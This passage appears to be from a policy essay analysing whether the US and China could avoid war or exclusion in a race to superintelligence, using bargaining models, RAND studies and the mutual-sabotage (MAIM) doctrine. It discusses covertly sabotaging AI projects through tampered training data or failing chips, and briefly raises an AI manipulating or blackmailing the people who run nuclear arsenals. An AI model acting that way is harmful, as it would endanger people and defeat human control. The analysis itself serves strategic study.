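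This qualification is serious because the United States and China may not know whether their goals for a world with superintelligence are incompatible. But the winner's good intentions would have to last as long as its advantage. A laggard could reasonably trust the current leader enough not to attack and still doubt that the promise would hold for fifty years.

### Bargaining over power itself

If a power shift is the problem, the two sides could bargain over the shift as well as over what they are dividing. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that divide territory, where each state's share in one period determines its odds of winning a war in the next. In the model, if small transfers of territory change the odds only slightly, war never occurs, because the state making the demands can always find one small enough that the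 other would rather concede than fight.

The weaker side can still be eliminated gradually, without a war. If war again costs it 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the state making the demands takes another two percentage points of the territory each period. Starting from an equal division, it eliminates the other after 25 periods.

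The outcome of such bargaining depends mainly on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. If extra territory helps only a little, the two sides settle at a stable division. If a small gain in territory greatly improves a state's odds, the side that starts out clearly weaker keeps conceding until it has little or nothing left. Fearon shows that this pattern depends little on who makes the offers.

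For AI, computer chips could take the place of territory. No one knows how the odds would depend on each side's share of the chips, but a strong effect is plausible. If AI systems speed up AI research, a state with 60% of the chips could improve its systems faster and turn a modest lead into a large one. Repeated bargaining over chips might then avoid a war but still end with one side excluded.

States may go to war rather than make a small concession that would sharply increase the other side's power. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* gives the example of a river or mountain range that gives a military advantage to whoever controls the far side. The paper applies the same reasoning to Finland, which refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. An actor that is behind in the AI race might refuse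 to give up a few data centers for the same reason, if it needed them to stay in the race.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) offers the most hopeful version of the argument. In its model, states bargain over both a disputed good and the military resources that determine who would win a war. A rising state can limit what it will be able to demand later by giving up some of those resources now. If the resources are useful only for war and the states can divide them freely, no shift in power leads to war, however large or fast the shift would otherwise be.

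In the running example, a leader on course for a 95% chance of winning could give up enough of its new strength that its chance rose only to 55%. The laggard would then accept 75% of today's pie, because it could count on 2.5 from next period on. The leader would get 0.25 today and 7.5 from next period on, worth 7 in all after discounting, compared with 3 from war. It would therefore gain by giving up most of its advantage, provided it could not take that advantage back.

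Chadefaux finds many historical cases of states that did something similar. In the eighteenth century, France kept its navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 put French and German coal and steel production under a common authority, so that German industry could grow without an uncontrolled shift in military power. An agreement to pool AI chips would follow the same logic.

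Chadefaux also describes several conditions under which such deals fail, and AI may meet most of them. One is that a state cannot give up what it knows. A leader can destroy or hand over its chips, but its researchers will still remember how to train the system. Chadefaux thinks this problem is less serious than it looks, because knowledge adds to power only when combined with material resources, and a state can cut those. If chips and algorithms contributed equally to power, a leader whose algorithms became four times as good could cancel the gain by giving up three-quarters of its chips. This works as long as algorithms improve slowly enough for the cuts to keep up. A leader whose AI was rapidly improving its own algorithms would have to keep giving up chips, and each round would need a new agreement.

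Another condition is that power may come only in large units. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon, since no state can have half of one. The rising state must then concede either too little to reassure its rival or so much that it becomes the side at risk. A trained AI model raises the same difficulty, because a state either has a copy of the weights or does not. If the leader gave the weights to a laggard with more factories and electricity, the laggard might become the leader. Chips are easier to divide, so a deal over power would probably have to cover chips rather than models.

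Resources that produce wealth as well as power are harder to trade. Warheads have almost no civilian use, so a state that dismantles them loses little income. But Chadefaux notes that China might not be willing to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbors. When a resource produces both, war can occur if the rising state is less patient than the declining one, because the rising state refuses to sacrifice income now for peace later. Chadefaux suggests that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy may be the most dangerous pairing, but warns that governments' patience is hard to measure. A powerful AI system that could design both medicines and weapons would be a resource of this kind.

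A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also weakens itself against all its other rivals. The United States could agree with China to give up half of its chips and then be more exposed to a third country with a serious AI program. Domestic opponents may also object. An assassin shot at the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930 after he signed a naval treaty that many on the right and in the army regarded as treason. A successor government could also start rebuilding what the state had given up.

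### Buying off the leader

The laggard might instead offer the leader concessions not to build the decisive system at all. The political scientist William Spaniel studies similar deals, in which one state makes concessions to persuade another not to build nuclear weapons. His *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) finds that when the threat of a preventive war is credible, the rising state chooses not to build. According to Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a short summary of this work, the other side need not concede anything in that case, or when building is too expensive to be worthwhile. If the rising state has a credible threat to build, concessions can persuade it to hold back.

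The running example shows how large those concessions might have to be. The two sides start with equal shares and even odds of winning a war, which would cost each of them 2. If the leader starts to build the decisive system, the laggard fights, because it expects 3 from war and only 1 if it doesn't fight. The leader then gets at most 3, less than the 5 it gets by leaving things as they are, so it does not build the system.

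If war instead costs the laggard 5, it will not fight. A leader that builds can then expect every pie from next period on, which is worth 9 today. To make holding back equally attractive, the laggard must give the leader at least 89% of every pie if building costs 1, or 56% if building costs 4. If building costs nothing, the laggard must give up everything.

The main reason to doubt that such a deal would work for AI is that a leader that stops would lose income as well as the chance of a decisive strategic advantage. Companies build ever more capable AI because they expect to profit from it, whereas a state that gives up a nuclear weapon saves money, since the weapon is expensive and earns nothing. The laggard may also have little to offer. A rich state can pay a poor one to give up a bomb program, but the leader in an AI race is likely to be rich already and may expect its AI to produce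 most of what the laggard could sell it.

The danger of the technology itself could reduce the share that the laggard must offer the leader. If building costs nothing but carries a 50% risk of leaving the leader with nothing, the laggard has to offer only half of everything the two sides divide. If the risk is 10%, it has to offer 90%. Better evidence about that risk may therefore do more to secure an agreement than concessions could.

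These deals also depend on timing. Spaniel (2019) shows that they fail when a preventive war is not credible today but will become so later. The rising state must build during this "window of opportunity" because it can expect no concessions once the window closes. He applies this to the Soviet bomb of 1949, since exhaustion after the Second World War at first made an American preventive attack implausible. The abstract for his talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Stanford FSI, 2016) adds that a state may build because it expects to lose the ability to do so. A country that expects tighter limits on its supply of AI chips has a similar reason to train its largest models now.

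Buying off the leader also requires the laggard to see whether the leader is building a decisive system. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can observe the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal its new strength only once it has it, and a rival that suspects this may strike without conclusive evidence. A leader that trained its decisive system inside an ordinary commercial data center could keep collecting the laggard's payments until the system was finished.

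## Whether a fearful rival would attack instead

A laggard that expects the winner to break its promise can accept exclusion or attack while it still has a chance of success. In Powell's models, it attacks when power will shift far enough within one period and the losses from war are small enough. To apply this to AI, a government would have to estimate how large, sudden and lasting the shift would be, and what it would lose and achieve by attacking.

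### How large the shift would be

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would negate the deterrents as well, which amounts to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). AI might negate them by locating submarines or mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defense good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

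James Fearon, who wrote *Rationalist explanations for war*, doubts that any of this would work against a well-prepared nuclear power. In his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying the other side's whole arsenal first or by stopping nearly every weapon that side launched.

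A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons caches at about the same time. An attacker that has to destroy 100 weapons, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each, destroys all of them only 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, at least one weapon still survives almost one time in ten. Fearon adds that the attacker could not know these percentages, because nobody can rehearse such a strike against a real opponent. The defender can also add more decoys. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be more than any computer can do.

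States can make the systems that control their weapons harder to disable by cyberattack. They already keep much of this equipment off outside networks, and they could isolate it more strictly and authenticate orders with random codes printed on paper. Cutting an arsenal's communications would also disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

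Missile defense has to cope with hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably and with cheap decoys. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. A threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

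If Fearon is right, even a huge economic lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the side that cares more may bid higher by accepting more risk.

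This would also make a winner's promise more credible, because a winner that broke it by force could suffer enormous damage from even a few surviving warheads. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a DSA from an "overwhelming" advantage, which would let its holder prevail with negligible losses. A winner with only a DSA might decide that excluding China was not worth the risk to American cities.

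Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he states himself. He has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who run an arsenal, though he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that one side might gain a large, temporary conventional advantage if it could clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its rival's. The countermeasures he describes take time to build, so a sudden shift could come before a state has strengthened its arsenal.

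The larger gap in Fearon's argument is that nuclear threats are believable only over vital interests. A government could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but probably not over an embargo on computer chips or malware that ruined a training run. Fearon therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI would make conquest possible, but much less reason to doubt that it would make exclusion possible without conquest.

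Even a non-nuclear war might be hard to win. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that militaries adapt quickly under the pressure of war, which would limit what even a perfect intelligence could achieve on the battlefield. The paper concludes that the first state to use AGI in war would gain less than people tend to expect, and that governments which accept this have less reason to attack preemptively.

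### How sudden and lasting it would be

The case for a sudden shift rests on AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher, copied 10,000 times. They call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". Even if this recursion only made overall progress ten times as fast, it would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

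In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, though this is a rough measure because it compares released models and developers keep their strongest systems internal. At an ordinary pace of progress, if one side is six months behind, it will have the leader's current systems in six months. But if only the leader had automated its research and so worked ten times as fast, it would make five years' worth of progress in that time. A small lead is therefore reassuring only if both sides automate research at about the same time, or if automation speeds it up much less than this.

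Michael Mazarr of RAND expects a slower change. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others. In biology and strategic decision-making, for example, outcomes depend on so many interacting causes that more intelligence may not bring proportionate gains. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would still have to make the products. On this view, there would be no single moment when one side could impose its will on the other.

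Fearon similarly argues that an AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train an army to use it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, assumes that large economies and militaries would need more than a few years to absorb AGI.

These delays matter less for attacks that need only software. An AI that found weaknesses in a rival's networks could exploit them within days, whereas a missile shield would take years to build. Power might therefore shift suddenly in cyberwarfare but gradually in almost everything else. A laggard would then have the most to fear from attacks on its computer systems, including the ones it needed to catch up.

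How long the shift would last is just as uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues think a first mover's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely. Delaney notes that a laggard might keep up by stealing model weights, even after the leader had automated its research, but that China might have too few chips to compete even with the same models. Delaney also sees the greatest danger of an attack when the leader pulls ahead over months or a few years. If the change is faster, the laggard may not notice until it is too late to attack, and if it is slower, there may be no DSA to prevent.

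### What the laggard believes

Mueller argues that the pace of progress and the real effects of AGI matter less for stability than leaders' beliefs about them. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, a leader who thinks a rival is about to become capable of one has a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

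Mazarr sees little sign of such fears so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and will stay there. Most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that, as AI improves and its leaders learn more, China will come to expect an American lead in superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. But Delaney also observes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the skeptics are wrong, China might notice the danger only when it is too late to respond.

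In the running example, in which war reduces the laggard's payoff by 2, the laggard fights only if it thinks its chance of being excluded is above about 56%. That chance is the probability that AI gives the winner a DSA multiplied by the probability that the winner then uses it. A laggard that put both at 70% would get 49% and would not attack. More doubt about the technology can therefore make up for less trust in the rival, and vice versa.

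This makes a non-exclusion agreement difficult to promote. Governments have little reason to negotiate one unless they think a DSA is possible, but the more firmly they believe it, the more reason the laggard has to attack. In issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2025) describes a similar dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. They can tell leaders how powerful AI may become and risk provoking an attack, or keep quiet and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily, but he recognizes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investment.

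### What an attack would cost and achieve

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the most direct study of the danger, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify four variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely.

One factor is the expected shift in power. According to the study, as quoted by Clark, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the laggard may think it has time to catch up.

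The second variable is how effective an attack would be. Mueller lists many possible targets, including data centers, chip factories, power plants, the models themselves and the researchers who build them. The attacker could use missiles, malware, saboteurs or assassins. A few very large data centers would be easier to attack than many small ones, so Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across dispersed, hardened sites with spare capacity. Knowledge is harder to destroy than buildings, so the leader's surviving researchers could start again.

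The third variable is how much an attacker must spend and risk. Missile strikes on American or Chinese soil could lead to nuclear war, and the victim would know who had launched them. A cyberattack takes few resources, and the victim may never identify the attacker. Mueller points out that an attack can be worth trying when the attacker spends and risks little, even if it will probably fail. But he notes that an attack small enough to conceal will usually do less damage. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a laggard, which might willingly lose its own weaker AI program if that also stopped the leader's.

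Finally, Burdette and Demelash consider whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. They include the case where a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting, which is the peace the laggard feared in the running example. A non-exclusion agreement would mainly affect this variable. A laggard that believed the promise would have less to fear from losing, though the agreement would not change how powerful AI became or how vulnerable the data centers were.

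The running example can also show when sabotage is worth the risk. Suppose that sabotage has a 60% chance of delaying the leader's system by five periods, and that the laggard keeps half of each pie until the system arrives and gets nothing afterwards. If the sabotage works, the laggard gets half of six pies, worth 2.34 today. If it fails, the laggard gets half of one pie, worth 0.5. Then

> sabotage is worth 0.6 × 2.34 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.61, before any escalation

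Keeping the peace is worth at most 1, so sabotage has an advantage of 0.61. If a nuclear war would reduce the laggard's payoff by 20, sabotage is worthwhile only if its chance of causing one is below about 3%. If the delay is two periods instead of five, sabotage is worth 1.01, and almost any risk of nuclear war is too high. Even if successful sabotage stopped the project forever, the laggard should not accept a risk above 11%. (All of these values are invented.)

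Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this conclusion to preventive attacks in general.

This result makes sense given their own variables. A state that already has AGI can use it to plan and carry out an attack, which makes success more likely and may reduce the cost. It also knows from experience what the technology can do, while a laggard would have to risk war on the basis of a forecast. The drafters of a non-exclusion agreement should therefore worry about attacks by the winner at least as much as attacks by the laggard. A promise to respect the loser's borders would not be enough if the winner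 could still sabotage every project that might end its monopoly.

### The threat of mutual sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace without any agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that seeks a strategic monopoly can expect rivals to disable its AI project before it succeeds, whether they fear its success or think it would lose control of its system. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default between the AI powers and could postpone superintelligence.

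A rival could respond in steps, beginning by spying on the project. It could then secretly sabotage it, for instance by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might not realize it had been attacked. If secret sabotage was not enough, the rival could openly attack a data center's cooling or power systems. Missile strikes on data centers would come later, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. Threats against other kinds of targets would come last.

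A state could try to escape the threat by moving its data centers underground. The paper estimates that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could still use hackers and insiders. It recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. It also recommends building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals do not attack facilities that only run consumer services.

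Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman raised several objections. In Mazarr's summary, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also block the attack, so the threat of attack might encourage it to go faster. Each side would watch the other for ambiguous signs of danger, and a misreading could start a war.

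In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against their technology, even when much less is at stake. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war.

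Delaney notes that threats can deter even without a clear threshold. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. A rival that began with small cyberattacks would also show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. The computing power used for AI is still concentrated enough that an attacker would not have to hit every target.

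These replies work better for covert sabotage than for the deterrence MAIM is supposed to provide. Sabotage that the victim doesn't recognize as an attack may slow its project but gives it no warning to stop, while an obvious attack may start the war both sides want to avoid. Mazarr also thinks the nuclear analogy behind MAIM is backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, and waiting too long could be fatal.

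Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, breaks the case for MAIM into four steps, beginning with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Delaney uses three premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the United States is ahead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force, and a 60% chance that the United States will respond by backing down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described.

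The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This can be consistent with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely, because Delaney's premise includes cyberattacks that might never lead to war. But the figure is too high to treat mutual sabotage as a safe substitute for an agreement.

### Promising not to attack

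Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't expect these promises to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little, but he thinks they could be a basis for further steps. The United States could also use its new AI capabilities with visible restraint, so that others do not think it means to subjugate them.

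The rest of his strategy, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*, does not depend on trust. The United States would gather better intelligence on AI progress in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and society harder to disrupt, for example by dispersing data centers, improving cybersecurity and preparing essential services to operate when damaged. An attacker could then expect its attack to fail and the United States to retaliate.

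Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to get the country through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, whoever builds it first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

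Both proposals would make an attack less attractive by making it less likely to work. Unlike a non-exclusion agreement, they don't depend on a rival's consent, since a state can harden its own data centers. But they do less for the side that is behind. If the leader's data centers are safe from attack and the leader still gains a DSA, the laggard has lost its best means of preventing exclusion and received nothing in return. Mazarr can accept this because he expects progress to be gradual and both sides to stay roughly even. A laggard that expects a sudden shift might see the leader's defenses as preparation for a bid for dominance, and attack before they are finished.

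Mueller describes this conflict between protection and reassurance in general terms. A state can discourage attacks by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or giving rivals a reason to be content with peace. Leaving its projects vulnerable might reassure a rival, but it would also make an attack more likely to succeed. Some measures avoid the conflict, such as better tools for identifying who carried out a cyberattack, which help deter attacks without threatening anyone. An agreement could also pair the two sides' concessions, so that the leader hardens its data centers only as it gives the laggard other protection against exclusion.

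### What states have done before

The closest historical parallel is attacks on rivals' nuclear programs. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. (Attacks on Iran's program are a more complicated case, because they followed a deal that limited it.) Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a few aircraft could destroy each one's main target in a single raid. A large AI program in a nuclear-armed state would be a much harder target.

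Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if the two states had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the state building the weapons was highly autocratic. So hostility mattered as well as the size of the coming shift, which fits the last of Burdette and Demelash's variables.

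A successful raid can also make the problem worse. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq had no determined weapons program before the Israeli attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Sabotage of an AI project could similarly persuade a government to take over a commercial program and hide it.

The United States twice considered attacking a rival that was about to build nuclear weapons, and both times held back. It was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But in mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would reduce Soviet industrial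 capacity by 30% to 40% without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, so the end of the American monopoly seemed less urgent than it was.

In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration worried about China's nuclear program. In July 1963, Averell Harriman, the American negotiator in Moscow, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study then argued that a Chinese bomb would not greatly change the balance of power, and that an attack would probably only delay the program. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

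These cases are encouraging because the United States refrained from attacking even though its rivals could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. But they are evidence for expecting restraint only under similar conditions. An attack on the Soviet Union looked indecisive and not worth the losses, and a Chinese bomb did not look decisive enough to justify a war. A government would have more reason to attack if it thought that a single AI project would give its rival permanent dominance and that malware could stop the project. The United States was also the stronger side both times, so it risked losing part of its advantage, whereas the laggard in an AI race might fear for its survival.

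There are fewer examples of a weaker state attacking a stronger one to escape a worsening position. Mueller mentions Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation and lost disastrously. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. But unlike Japan, China has a nuclear deterrent to fall back on.

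The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a state can attack a rival over a threat that does not exist. After the September 11 attacks, according to a RAND study, American leaders recast their national security strategy and promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program. Debs and Monteiro use the invasion to illustrate their theory that poor information about a rival's investments can cause preventive war. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that have made no such investments.

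Better tools for sabotaging AI could have the same effect. If a government could easily stop a suspected project, it would need less evidence before acting and would make more mistakes. It might attack a laggard that had kept every term of a non-exclusion agreement but could not prove it.

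## Whether cheating could be detected and punished in time

A government is safer from a mistaken attack if it can prove it has kept an agreement, and it has less reason to cheat if it could not hide doing so. Both effects depend on how much rivals can observe and whether they would still have time to act.

### How repeated dealings enforce a promise

States can keep an agreement that no court enforces if they expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose two states face the same choice in every period, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one cheats while the other holds back, the cheater gets 5 in that period. The other side then stops cooperating for good, and each gets 1 per period from the race that follows. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ... = 30, while cheating is worth 5 now and 9 later, for a total of 14. Each side keeps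 the agreement because cheating is worth less, not because it trusts the other, and this holds for any discount factor of at least 0.5.

The punishment works only if the cheater is still in the contest afterwards. Let x be the chance that a breach brings permanent victory, worth 5 in every later period. If the breach fails, the two sides race as before. Each later period is then worth 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, on average. With a discount factor of d, restraint pays only if

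> 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d(1 + 4x)/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d + 4dx, which simplifies to

> x ≤ 1 − 1/(2d)

The limit is about 44% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 49% at 0.99, and it never exceeds 50%. In an ordinary repeated game, patience helps cooperation because a patient state gives more weight to the punishment. Here, a patient state also gives more weight to permanent victory. A perfectly patient state ignores the one-time gain from cheating and compares 3 per period from cooperating with 1 + 4x from cheating, where x is the chance of permanent victory. These are equal when x is one half, so patience alone cannot sustain the agreement if the chance is higher.

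A better peace raises the chance of victory needed to make cheating worthwhile. If the two sides shared enough of the gains from AI that restraint was worth 4 to each, that threshold would be 72% at a discount factor of 0.9. But a would-be cheater acts on its own estimate of x, so a government that overrates its program or its secrecy may cheat when its real chance is 20%. The mutual optimism that can prevent two sides from signing an agreement can also lead one of them to break an agreement it has signed.

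Once a state has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), x is close to 1 and the agreement fails at any discount factor. Repeated dealings can therefore support limits that stop either side from reaching a DSA, but they can't make a state that has one keep its promise.

### Why governing parties give up power

Similarly, in democracies, a party that controls the army and police hands both to its opponents after losing a vote. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, explains this by imagining that a coin toss chooses the government. The losers accept the result if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss. The winners toss again when their term ends because refusing would provoke violent resistance.

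Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns an earlier version of this argument into a formula. Each party can contest elections or try to seize power permanently, and fighting destroys part of what there is to govern. A party prefers elections if

> its chance of winning an election ≥ (1 − the share that fighting destroys) × its chance of seizing power

If fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake and the parties are equally strong, each needs at least a 40% chance of winning an election to accept one. A party with a 90% chance of seizing power by force needs at least a 72% chance. A state with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) might have a 99% chance of seizing power and expect to destroy only 1%, so it would accept an election only if it had at least a 98% chance of winning.

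Fearon objects that this does not explain why anyone holds elections, because a real coin would do as well, and parties that dislike risk would rather let one side govern and divide the spoils in fixed shares. Przeworski replies that no contract can cover every situation. Whoever governs decides whatever the contract leaves open, and can use those decisions to weaken its rivals until it no longer needs to honor the contract. The parties therefore fix what they can in a constitution and take turns controlling the rest.

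The drafters of a non-exclusion agreement cannot foresee everything a superintelligent system might make possible, so the winner would decide much that the text does not mention. Two countries also cannot easily take turns holding a decisive strategic advantage, because the first holder would have to give it up.

*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) also relies on changes in power. In its model, two parties divide a fixed pie in every period, and whichever is in power has the final say. Their strength rises and falls by chance. Tacit cooperation can lead the stronger party to leave something for the weaker one, and each party's share depends on its recent history as well as its current strength. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), adds that requiring a supermajority can reduce compromise, even though such rules are meant to restrain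 whoever holds power. A formal limit written into an agreement may therefore not add to the restraint a winner would show anyway.

Compromise becomes harder when a government can change what its successor inherits. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* models parties that curb their own spending in office because they expect later governments to do the same. If the government can issue debt, intense competition can end this cooperation. A state that led in AI could constrain its rival far more than debt constrains a later government, since it could decide whether the rival ever took the lead.

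Fearon's own explanation of democracy depends on citizens, who can remove a ruler only if enough of them rebel at once. Each citizen sees only part of what the government does. In a version of his model where small protests go unnoticed, the ruler gives the citizens nothing, because they cannot coordinate. Regular elections solve this problem because, if the ruler cancels or blatantly rigs one, everybody sees it at the same time and knows that everybody else has seen it.

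An AI agreement could use the same device. If inspections took place on published dates, allies, neutral countries and officials inside the offending government could all recognize a refusal as a signal. They would still need the power to respond. Przeworski observes that votes no longer show who would win a fight once war becomes a technical profession. A government whose AI could replace soldiers and police would have even less to fear from its own citizens.

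Przeworski's evidence also suggests that restraint lasts longer when nobody dominates, since democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds over two-thirds of legislative seats. Wealth matters more than the balance of seats. When he wrote in 1999, no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. *Democracy as an equilibrium* (Przeworski 2005) explains that parties in developed societies have too much at stake to turn against democracy. In the repeated game, this corresponds to raising the value of restraint from 3 to 4, which helps sustain restraint as long as a coup might fail, but much less if success is almost certain.

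### The time available to respond

Rivals can keep x low only if they can stop a breach before it succeeds. The test is

> time to detect a breach + time to respond < breakout time

A government has to detect cheating and decide how to respond before it can take countermeasures. Suppose that intelligence agencies need three months to notice a secret project, the government needs two to check the evidence and consult its allies, and restarting its own program or disabling the rival's takes four. The full response would take nine months, which is fast enough if breakout takes a year but too slow if it takes six months. If automation made research ten times as fast, a one-year project would take about five weeks, and the cheater could finish before anyone noticed.

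Imperfect monitoring can be enough to deter cheating. If a breach fails when rivals detect it in time and succeeds otherwise, x is the chance of escaping timely detection. At a discount factor of 0.9, a 56% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. If an undetected breach would succeed only half the time, an 11% chance is enough.

False alarms make the agreement much harder to sustain. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a false alarm could turn the threat of mutual sabotage into a real attack. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing for superintelligence and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the repeated game, if honest states face a 5% chance per period of a false alarm that ends cooperation for good, restraint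 is worth about 24 instead of 30, and the highest tolerable x falls from 44% to 27%. With a 10% chance, the highest tolerable x is 18%. Milder penalties for a first suspicion would limit this damage, but would also give a real cheater more time.

### What an inspection gives away

Inspection is the obvious remedy for poor information, but states have rarely agreed to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to the same balance of power at a lower cost. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect, so something must make inspection itself dangerous.

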